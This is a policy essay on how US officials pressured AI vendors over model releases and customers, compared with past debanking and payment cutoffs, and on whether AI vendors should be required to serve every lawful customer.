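Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The request came before the framework existed, and it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under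 restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the government's role differently to its staff and to the public. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the customers trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public wording doesn't imply a government veto, but Axios reported that the government had approved each participant, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI itself said customers needed clearance first.

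A lawful company outside the group of 20 could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never put its name forward.

There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. It had been showing the government the model for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the reason was the model's hacking ability, which was similar to that of Mythos. OpenAI presented the preview as the quickest way to a general release.

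But OpenAI could not safely assume that it could decline, even if no official threatened it. Lutnick, whose department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market twelve days earlier, spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. According to SmarterX, a marketing site, Altman called the extra testing period "not a bad idea" but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

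On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare. The framework was still secret, so it was unclear which models it covered, who could see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

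Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank hostile to the administration, and had made the case at greater length there in August. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together amount to one because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. On this view, the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

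The conclusion does not depend on Conner's politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the executive order as an approval system that was voluntary in name only. Transformer reached a similar conclusion but was less troubled by it, since truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight.

"Licensing" fits the effect on OpenAI, which waited for permission and then launched, but it fits the procedure less well. An ordinary licence has published criteria and a law behind it, and a refused applicant can usually appeal. Just Security, a site on law and national security, points out that the administration could not lawfully have required a permit without an existing or new statute. The administration avoids that problem when a company accepts a request, because the company has no order to challenge.

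The campaign group Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request for the framework in August and sued four government offices on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group wanted the framework's contents, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't find out if it had. When the OCC investigated political refusals by banks, it could at least read nine banks' internal files.

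### The Pentagon as a refused customer

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government was the customer. Anthropic sold Claude to the Defense Department but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". That wording would prevent vendors from setting limits stricter than the law.

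Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered, lawfully obtained personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose and that a private company should not dictate military decisions. The dispute was therefore less about any planned use than about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

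On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or exploit. Formal notice came in early March, so some accounts date the designation to that month.

The designation put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, because military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, a lawful customer, two uses of its model, and the Pentagon then tried to make others stop dealing with the company. Texas put similar pressure on banks in 2021, when it excluded those with policies against the gun industry from its bond business. Texas did this through its choice of suppliers, whereas the Pentagon used a law about sabotage.

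The Pentagon case has a formal order, a stated legal basis and a large public record, and Anthropic could contest the order. It sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws with different routes of appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under one law and the president's instruction to agencies. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

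These early rulings let Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies while the Pentagon continued to exclude it. Both cases were still pending in June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Rozenshtein, who thought the export order had at least a plausible basis, called the designation "legally dubious".

The dispute also affects how to interpret the June export order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to similarly control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This suggests retaliation. But a different department issued the order, it lasted less than three weeks, and the White House restricted OpenAI's model before the order ended.

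A buyer as large as the Pentagon can demand "any lawful use" as a condition of a contract, but a payday lender lacks the leverage to demand the same of its bank.

### Payment companies and AI image services

AI companies are also customers of payment companies, and can lose service in the same way as Pornhub or itch.io.

Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them, allowed lawful adult content. In spring 2025 it tightened its content rules under pressure from its payment partners, and in May it banned models that imitate real people. Its card processor cut it off on 23 May anyway. Civitai told users that they had not caused the cutoff, which it attributed to the processor's policy on AI services with adult content.

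There is no sign that an official asked for the cut-off. In Anthony's terms the closure was operational, though four days earlier President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That law did not cover most of what remained on Civitai, because invented characters cannot give or withhold consent. Civitai had no order to challenge, and the main public account of the reasons comes from Civitai itself.

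The images at issue in the Grok dispute were far more harmful. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on his social network X. Around New Year 2026, users had it alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. On 9 January, X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through public replies to Grok. Critics then called on card networks and processors to act, because subscribers were now paying for access to the tool that made the images.

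No payment company publicly cut X off that month. X announced further limits on editing pictures of real people, while regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

Civitai, the smaller site, lost card payments even though it had already banned models of real people, while X kept them even though its chatbot had produced sexual images of real people without their consent. Posner's explanation of the Backpage case may apply here too, since Civitai brought in little revenue and a dispute with X would have been expensive. Two cases can't establish that, and the companies did not explain their decisions. Mastercard already had wide discretion under Rule 5.12.7, and the June 2026 additions on synthetic images would now give it clearer grounds to act over images like Grok's.

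### Where the payment cases fit

The same four questions apply to the older disputes.

| Case | Formal order | Stated legal basis | Public record | Way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Two procurement laws | Statements, court filings and rulings | Lawsuits in two courts |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Yes | Export rules, of doubtful reach | A leaked letter and Anthropic's account | A customer's lawsuit, dropped without a ruling |
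| Backpage, 2015 | A "cease and desist" letter with no legal force | Money-laundering law | Letters and emails from the lawsuit | An injunction within five months |
| Payday lenders, from 2013 | Subpoenas to banks, but no order to drop lenders | Fraud law, for the subpoenas | Internal emails, released later | A lawsuit, settled after five years |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | No, a request | None published | OpenAI's statements and press reports | None known |
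| WikiLeaks, 2010 | No | None from officials | Company statements | A contract claim against an Icelandic acquirer |
| Civitai, 2025 | No | None | Civitai's notice to users | None known |

Customers do not necessarily fare better under a formal order. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 within hours of one, whereas the Chicago bank kept its payday lender for four months after the FDIC began to press it. But a formal order gives a court something to examine. Legion could sue within eleven days because Anthropic had announced the letter, and nobody disputed that Commerce was responsible.

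The GPT-5.6 launch is closest to that Chicago case. The bank wanted to keep its client and OpenAI wanted an open launch, and both gave way to officials who had issued no order but had power over them. OpenAI's customers were better informed because the company disclosed the request on launch day, whereas the FDIC's dealings with the bank became public only through investigations.

The April 2026 rule that stops OCC and FDIC supervisors from pressing banks over reputation risk does not apply to the White House or the Commerce Department. Officials also cited national security as their reason for restricting AI models, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess that reason.

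WikiLeaks ranks low in the table because the Treasury declined to use its formal power to impose sanctions. Sanctions would have hurt the organisation more than the card block did, but they would have been a US government decision that it could challenge in a US court. WikiLeaks and its partners instead spent years suing Valitor, a company that said it was following the card networks' orders.

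## Do refused customers stop, or go elsewhere?

Officials who press a company to drop a customer usually want the customer to stop doing something, so the pressure fails if the customer finds another supplier. WikiLeaks found several replacements for card donations but collected far less money through them. The payday lenders that sued over Operation Choke Point still had bank accounts and healthy profits three years later. Two cases can't show what usually happens, but economists have since followed thousands of firms in the trades that Choke Point affected.

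### Firms that lost a bank in Operation Choke Point

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025) uses confidential loan records from the Federal Reserve's tests of whether large banks could survive a crisis. The records cover every business loan commitment above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, which is about three quarters of US business lending by volume. For each quarter from spring 2012 to spring 2016, they show the amount a bank had committed to a firm, the interest rate, the repayment date and any collateral, as well as the firm's debts, profits and investment.

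The economists started from the FDIC's list of high-risk merchants and removed the categories that were probably illegal, such as Ponzi schemes. That left 5,670 firms, many of them sellers of tobacco, medicines, guns or ammunition. They also removed financial firms, including the few payday lenders that borrowed from banks of this size. The study therefore doesn't cover payday lending, the trade that the FDIC pressed hardest.

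The study's timeline lists eleven targeted banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Each came under pressure on a different date, and other large banks never did. The economists compared lending to firms of similar size in the same narrow industry and state. They measured how much more a targeted bank's lending changed after it came under pressure than untargeted banks' lending did over the same months. If tobacco wholesalers in Ohio had wanted to borrow less that year, both groups of banks would have lent them less, and the comparison would show no effect.

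Targeted banks cut the credit they offered to affected firms by 4.6 per cent. The cut was almost entirely to small and medium-sized firms (assets under $250 million), whose credit from these banks fell by about 10 per cent. Larger firms had no measurable cut. Among the smaller firms, the size of the cut did not depend on profits or debts, so the banks do not seem to have singled out the riskiest borrowers.

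Two checks make it more likely that the pressure caused the cut. Lending by the two groups of banks had moved together before the targeting began, and the effect disappeared when the economists replaced the targeted banks' real dates with random ones.

The firms then changed banks. A firm's chance of losing a targeted bank in any quarter rose by 4.5 percentage points, compared with a usual 4.8 per cent chance of losing any bank. Firms kept their existing untargeted banks and formed relationships with new ones 74 per cent more often than before. Their total credit, interest rates, profits and investment did not change significantly. In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, Billy Xu, one of the four economists, said that when one bank gives up business, "another bank steps in and takes advantage of that".

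After the move, smaller firms' loans came due sooner and more often required collateral, across all their lenders. Small firms that were already heavily in debt got modestly less credit in total, presumably because a new bank had less reason to take them on. Large, profitable firms got more, and Sachdeva and colleagues suggest these firms were protecting themselves against losing another bank.

### What the loan records leave out

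The Justice Department blacked out the names of the banks it subpoenaed, so the economists relied mainly on an expert witness for the lenders to identify them. He may have been wrong about why some of the banks withdrew, but that would matter less for tracking refused customers, because the firms had to replace the credit whatever the bank's reason.

The $1 million threshold is a more serious limit. A gun shop with a small overdraft doesn't appear in the records, and neither would NorthState, the cheque-cashing company that nine banks and credit unions turned away. The economists partly answer this objection by noting that firms' total debt did not change relative to their assets, which suggests that small banks and other lenders were not filling a gap. But that check also covers only firms big enough to be in the data.

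The study measures loans, but Choke Point began with payments. A firm can manage for some months without a new loan, but an online shop that can't collect payments has to close almost at once. Credit was also fairly easy to get between 2012 and 2016, a period the economists call benign. They add that a ban covering every bank might have had quite different results. Xu compares the operation to turning off one tap in a row of running ones.

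### Coal companies, cannabis shops and adult sites

Restrictions were more widespread in the coal industry. From about 2015, banks around the world adopted policies that limited or ended their financing of coal mines and coal-fired power stations. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) estimates that the banks with such policies had previously supplied 60 per cent of the industry's debt.

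Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of possible coal deals that it ruled out. At its strictest, Barclays' policy ruled out 93 per cent of these deals, and the Japanese bank MUFG's ruled out only 14 per cent. They then gave each coal company an exposure score based on which banks it had borrowed from between 2009 and 2013, before most of the policies existed. A company that had borrowed mainly from Barclays would score much higher than one that had borrowed mainly from MUFG.

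A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to bank exit policies, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly exposed one, reduced annual borrowing by about 20 per cent. Small companies and mining companies lost the most. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies formed relationships with banks that had no exit policy, or that they sold shares to raise money instead. Power stations with highly exposed owners were more likely to close. The manuscript estimated the avoided emissions at about one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

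Coal was in trouble for other reasons, so a company might have borrowed less because it wanted less credit. To rule this out, Green and Vallee compared banks lending to the same company in the same year, and found that those with strict policies lent less than those with weak policies or none. They say their data on each bank's share of a joint loan are too noisy to rule out every kind of substitution.

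Green and Vallee attribute the contrast with Choke Point mainly to the number of banks involved, since only a few withdrew under Choke Point and most withdrew from coal. That is probably the main reason, but the industries also differ. A coal mine needs a very large loan for decades, usually from banks that already know it well, while a tobacco wholesaler needs less money for less time. Refused customers have more trouble finding a replacement when the service is scarce and slow to arrange.

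Companies also don't always carry out the refusals they announce. Before the wider coal policies, several banks said they would limit lending to companies that practised mountaintop removal, which is mining that blasts away the summit to reach the coal. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found no meaningful change in average lending or in the mining. They concluded that the banks made the announcements under pressure and to look greener. Larger banks and those under media scrutiny were more likely to follow through.

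Cannabis shops show a third outcome, in which refused firms survive but do worse. The shops were legal under state law, but many banks were unwilling to hold their cash because federal law still banned the drug. Berger and Seegert (2024), in *Half Banked*, found that only half of these businesses had cash management services from a financial institution. Shops with these services charged 8.3 per cent more at retail, paid wholesalers 7.3 per cent less, sold 19 per cent more and made 40 per cent higher profits. Some of that gap may exist because better-run shops find it easier to get a bank. Shops without a bank kept trading, so counting only closures would miss any effect of the refusals on profits.

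No comparable study of adult sites seems to exist, but two of the earlier disputes suggest what happens when they are refused. Backpage made its adult ads free, and itch.io at first relisted only its free adult games. Both sites kept hosting adult material but gave up the income from it. That is a weak result for campaigners who wanted the material gone, while the game developers and performers who had earned money from it lost that income.

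### How the number of refusing suppliers changes the result

Refusals harm customers most when there are few suppliers and most of them refuse together. A small example with invented figures shows how quickly the harm grows.

Suppose five payment processors each serve 200 vape shops, 1,000 shops in all. The service is worth $1,000 a year to each shop, and switching processors costs a shop $300. Each processor will take on up to 100 more vape shops, because its risk department limits its exposure to the trade.

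| Processors that refuse | Shops refused | Places at the others | Shops left without service | Cost to the shops in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 0 | $60,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 | $190,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 200 | 400 | $460,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 100 | 700 | $730,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If one processor refuses, its 200 shops each pay $300 to move and none loses the service, but if all five refuse, every shop loses it. For most firms in the loan records, Choke Point resembles the top row. Coal is closer to the third row, because the banks with exit policies had served 60 per cent of the market, the same share as the refusing processors in that row.

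The result depends heavily on the number of spare places. If each processor could accept any number of new shops, one willing processor could serve all the refused shops. No shops would then be without service in the first four rows, and only the fifth refusal would stop anyone.

Card payment acquirers can all refuse a merchant without agreeing among themselves, because thousands of them follow the rules of the same two large networks. A decision by Visa and Mastercard can therefore leave a merchant with no acquirer able to process its card payments. For this reason, DataCell could not take card donations for WikiLeaks even after it had signed with an acquirer.

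### The suppliers open to a refused AI customer

No AI vendor can bind the others in this way. When Anthropic bans a customer, the ban applies only to Anthropic and resellers of its models, so OpenAI or Google can sign the customer the same day.

The usual estimates of AI market shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has less reason to favour one vendor and can see which AI companies its business customers pay. In April 2026, 34.4 per cent of those businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By August, OpenAI was regaining ground in Ramp's figures (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026).

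These figures are rates of use, not market shares, because a business that pays both companies counts towards both. The sample is also limited to American firms that chose Ramp's software. Still, the data show two vendors of similar size whose positions can reverse within months. A customer that loses one can turn to the other, while a merchant that loses both Visa and Mastercard has few alternatives.

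A refused customer can also turn to open-weight models. How good a substitute they are depends on how far they trail the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

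The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Both measures compare open models only with closed ones that have been released or tested, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Raschka's figures also bear on the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5 on his index, and Ergo matched it on 1 December. Anyone abroad could therefore download a model of that general ability within five months of the order. But a general index is a poor measure of hacking ability, which was what worried officials.

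Some customers have already moved to open models without being refused. Users of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of many models, can switch models easily. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80 per cent of its traffic between May and September 2025, when they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of text) and open models cost $0.23. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23 per cent, although their total use was still rising. The two figures cover slightly different sets of models, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

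### The cost of moving

OpenRouter's customers are the ones who find it easiest to leave. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that they are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch, and that large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data. Those companies switch more slowly because they have tested and approved their systems with a particular model. A start-up that sells a legal research tool would have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, recheck the summaries on real contracts, and perhaps ask its law-firm clients to accept a different supplier. That could take weeks, but it would not close the business.

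Large companies seldom change vendors. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of teams did so in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of large companies using three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 per cent. The switching rate counts only customers who chose to leave, so it greatly understates how well a company that already uses three vendors' models could cope with losing one.

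Some companies build systems that let them switch AI vendors. JPMorgan designed the AI portal used by its 200,000 or more employees to move between outside models, and its chief data officer said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". This protects the bank, which has itself repeatedly declined to serve a conservative retailer, from being cut off by a single supplier. A small business can rarely afford the same protection, although a gateway service gives it part of the benefit.

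*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents an economic model of a vendor that sells access to its AI while competing with its own customers, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. The vendor gains by treating those customers badly only if they can't easily leave. The model has one supplier because, according to the paper, many businesses depend on a single vendor in practice even when others exist. The paper also notes that gateways and similar software weaken the effect by making it easier to use several vendors. OpenAI's new requirements for gateways could therefore make it harder for customers to leave.

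Individual customers can switch services most easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 chatbot users and found that 82.4 per cent used at least two services, with an average of nearly three. The sample was small, and its members were unusually keen on technology, so the share among all users is probably lower. Someone who already uses several services can turn to another if one closes her account, though she may lose her saved conversations.

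### Customers in excluded regions

Within days of Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule, Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, was offering Claude's users in China a package for moving to its own model. Users who moved got a weaker product at first, but Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models, about three months behind Claude on Raschka's measure. At least some of the revenue Anthropic gave up probably went to the Chinese laboratories it regards as a threat.

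That outcome does not prove that the rule failed, because Anthropic meant it to keep Claude away from the Chinese military and from developers who might copy it, and a customer that switches to a Chinese model serves both aims. If the aim had been to slow Chinese companies' use of AI, the switch would count as a failure, and it may even have helped that use grow by bringing local developers more customers and more money for training.

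Other refused customers try to keep using the product by hiding who they are. Resellers breach the vendor's terms by selling access to its models in places where the vendor does not. They can charge for this access only because the vendor has refused it, and stricter exclusion raises the price excluded users will pay. The card industry's equivalent is transaction laundering.

People who buy access through a reseller can lose it without notice, the reseller may read whatever they type, and they can't be sure they are getting the model they paid for. A company with trade secrets or a legal department will usually prefer a weaker model that it can run itself, so resellers' customers are mainly individuals and people who don't mind the risks.

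The size of this trade is hard to judge from outside, because Anthropic's total of banned accounts does not separate resale from other violations.

### Moving the customer or buying time

An AI vendor's refusal to help with ordinary work therefore mostly sends the customer elsewhere. If Claude will not help a think tank with its website, the think tank can ask another chatbot. A publisher of erotic fiction can run an open-weight model on rented computers, though the quality will be somewhat lower and it will take a technician's time. The work still gets done, and the customer bears a cost similar to the $300 in the example.

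The publisher may then find that payments are the harder problem. Civitai shared image models that anyone could download, so it had no AI vendor to refuse it, but it still lost its card processor. For a lawful business of that kind, the decisive refusal comes from the card industry, which has two large networks.

A vendor may have good reasons to refuse ordinary work even though somebody else will do it. It may not want to take part, as Citigroup did not want to finance certain gun sales. But it can monitor only the customers it keeps. If those it refuses switch to an open-weight model, the model's maker can't monitor them either, and they can strip out its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. If a refused customer was doing something harmful, the refusal may have moved the activity out of sight.

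A refusal does stop customers for as long as nobody else sells the withheld ability, as was the case when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The other rows of the table are then irrelevant, because customers have no other supplier.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor. If those lags hold, a model that a vendor withholds in April will have a downloadable equivalent between August and November. The wait could be longer if the withheld model was well ahead of anything on sale, and a model that matches its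 test scores may not have the same success against real systems.

Rivals with closed models can end the exclusivity sooner. By late June, less than three months after Anthropic held back Mythos, OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which reportedly had similar hacking ability. If OpenAI had sold it to everyone without safeguards, instead of limiting it at the White House's request, Anthropic's restraint would have delayed public access to that ability by less than three months.

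That time is useful only if someone uses it to fix things. Security teams with early access can find and repair flaws. If they repair a flaw in May, an attacker who downloads an equally capable model in November can't exploit it. Unrepaired systems stay exposed, and a vendor that still refuses a lawful security firm in November is denying it a tool that attackers can already get.

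## Should AI vendors have to serve every lawful customer?

The security firm that a vendor still refuses in November has no legal way to make the vendor sell to it. US companies, including AI vendors, may generally choose their customers. Several writers want to change that, mostly to protect start-ups that compete with their own suppliers.

A duty to serve obliges a company to accept any lawful customer on fair terms, as a telephone company must. A non-discrimination rule requires only that a company treat similar customers alike, so it can still refuse a type of work if it refuses everyone.

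### What US law already forbids

An 1866 federal law prohibits racial discrimination in making contracts, so a vendor may not refuse customers because of their race. A vendor must also honour its contracts, as the Valitor case in Iceland showed. The laws against debanking apply to financial companies, not to AI vendors.

Antitrust law gives little help to competitors that a vendor refuses to serve. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), US law lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with a rival in most cases. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in 1985, after the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it has since described that case as close to the limit of antitrust liability. Like the Aspen owner, Anthropic ended an existing arrangement when it cut off Windsurf. But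 a start-up would first have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, which is hard when the company has two large rivals.

The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products. But the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, as Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) note in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

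### The argument for a duty

The argument has four premises, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

The first is that businesses can no longer do without AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler call the models essential infrastructure. They report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, the start-up funding programme, were built around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. That is good evidence about new software companies, but much weaker evidence about a dental practice or a tobacco wholesaler, which could lose its AI account and carry on.

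The second premise is that a few companies control access. Some scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the idea with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful, and competition would push the price so low that neither owner could recover the cost of building.

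Training a leading model is similarly expensive, but Goldstein and Salib argue that training an equally good one costs far less six months later. They also think having the most users no longer gives a vendor a decisive lead, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems in purpose-built virtual environments. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to four months, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument.

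Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months after each big release. A start-up that loses access to the current leader may not survive until the next one appears. They also suggest that short leads can become lasting control, but their own figures count against this. OpenAI's share of the market fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later.

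The third premise, that vendors have a conflict of interest, is the strongest. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to favour Harvey over the start-up behind the paralegal's research tool. All three large vendors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms cover competing products as well. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch.

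Goldstein and Salib do not answer this premise. They deliberately leave out the effects of one company owning several layers of the industry, and the conflict arises from that ownership.

The last premise is that lawmakers have imposed such duties before. English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century, and Congress barred unfair discrimination by railways in 1887 and by telephone companies in 1934. The telephone case is the most instructive, and Lawrence describes it in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which he wrote as policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He recounts that the Bell System provided more than 85 per cent of local service and forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission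 weakened that ban in its *Carterfone* decision. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem followed.

Lawrence's history shows that opening a bottleneck can lead to new products that its owner would have kept out. But most people whom Bell refused could not switch to another telephone company, whereas a start-up that loses access to Claude has other suppliers.

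### What each proposal would forbid

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. The rule covers prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer gets. The vendor's own applications count as customers, so Anthropic could not give its own coding assistant better service than a rival's.

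The draft would also bar a vendor from making customers buy an unnecessary product to get access, favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching models or using several, or using customers' confidential business information to compete with them. The vendor would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service.

The exceptions are broad. A vendor does not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or named on US sanctions, export-control or security lists. It may also act against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and security incidents.

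Ramzanali and Wheeler want much the same rule, and the other Brookings article endorses it while rejecting an outright ban on vendors selling applications. Ramzanali co-wrote two of the three pieces, so the three amount to one proposal with several supporters.

The blogger vrypan went further in July 2026, arguing that vendors should become common carriers, companies that must serve the public without discrimination. Vendors could charge as much as customers would pay, but they could no longer ban distillation, since customers could use the answers they bought for any lawful purpose, including training a rival model. vrypan expects this to raise prices, because a vendor that sold access below cost would be subsidising its future competitors.

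Applied to refusals that have already happened, the two proposals give different results.

| Refusal | Ramzanali and Rajan's draft | vrypan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf because a rival may buy it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic bars companies with Chinese owners | Allowed in most cases | Not addressed |
| A vendor forbids training rival models on its answers | Unclear | Forbidden |
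| A vendor declines explicit fiction for every customer | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, since the rule covers the use of answers, not the writing of them |

Most safety rules would survive a duty to serve lawful customers, because they apply to everyone. A rule that gives some customers more access than others would be harder to defend. If OpenAI approved a large security firm for its strongest cyber model and rejected an independent researcher, the researcher could claim to be similarly situated, and a court would have to decide whether the difference in treatment was reasonable.

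The draft also applies beyond competitors, because it forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person or class of persons. The Heartland Institute could argue that Claude's refusal broke this rule, and Anthropic might reply that it was acting against deceptive activity. The draft doesn't define "deceptive", so a vendor could stretch the exception to cover opinions it considers false.

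### How closely an AI vendor resembles a card network

Declining a harmful task while keeping the customer is easier for an AI vendor than for a card network, because the vendor can read each request. A duty to keep accounts open would therefore be easier to impose on AI vendors.

A duty to answer every request is also harder to justify for AI vendors, because it was designed for companies that carry other people's words and an AI model composes its own. Visa moved money for Pornhub but did not make the videos, while an AI model would write the fraudulent email itself. Lawrence makes the same point about telephone networks, which he calls "merely passive pipes".

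That difference affects liability. The long lawsuit against Visa concerns what it allegedly knew about a merchant, whereas an AI vendor may be sued over its own model's words, as Character Technologies was after a teenager who had been talking to one of its chatbots killed himself. *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom (Barthold, 2026), reports that a federal judge let his mother's case proceed and that the parties later settled. Telephone companies generally aren't liable for what callers say. A legislature that made AI vendors answer every lawful request would have to give them similar protection, or they would be liable for harm the law had forbidden them to prevent.

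Merchants have fewer substitutes for the two card networks than developers have for AI vendors, so on this point the case for a duty to serve is stronger for the networks. Yet no US law requires either network to accept a merchant. Brookings concedes that a vendor's refusal hurts a competitor only if the competitor has no alternative, and that developers currently have several. It still supports a rule because all three large vendors now sell to the same businesses and might all refuse the same competitor.

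Chinese open-weight models would then be the main fallback, and the US government could restrict them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes a researcher who was "very worried" about losing access to all of them. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could lead to restrictions even on models made without it. If the government restricted these models, the best argument against a duty to serve every lawful customer would be much weaker.

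### Whether a duty would violate free speech

Card networks and AI vendors also differ in how strongly they can claim that refusing a customer is expression. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that ordering a company to carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if" the company is expressing something of its own that the order would alter or disrupt.

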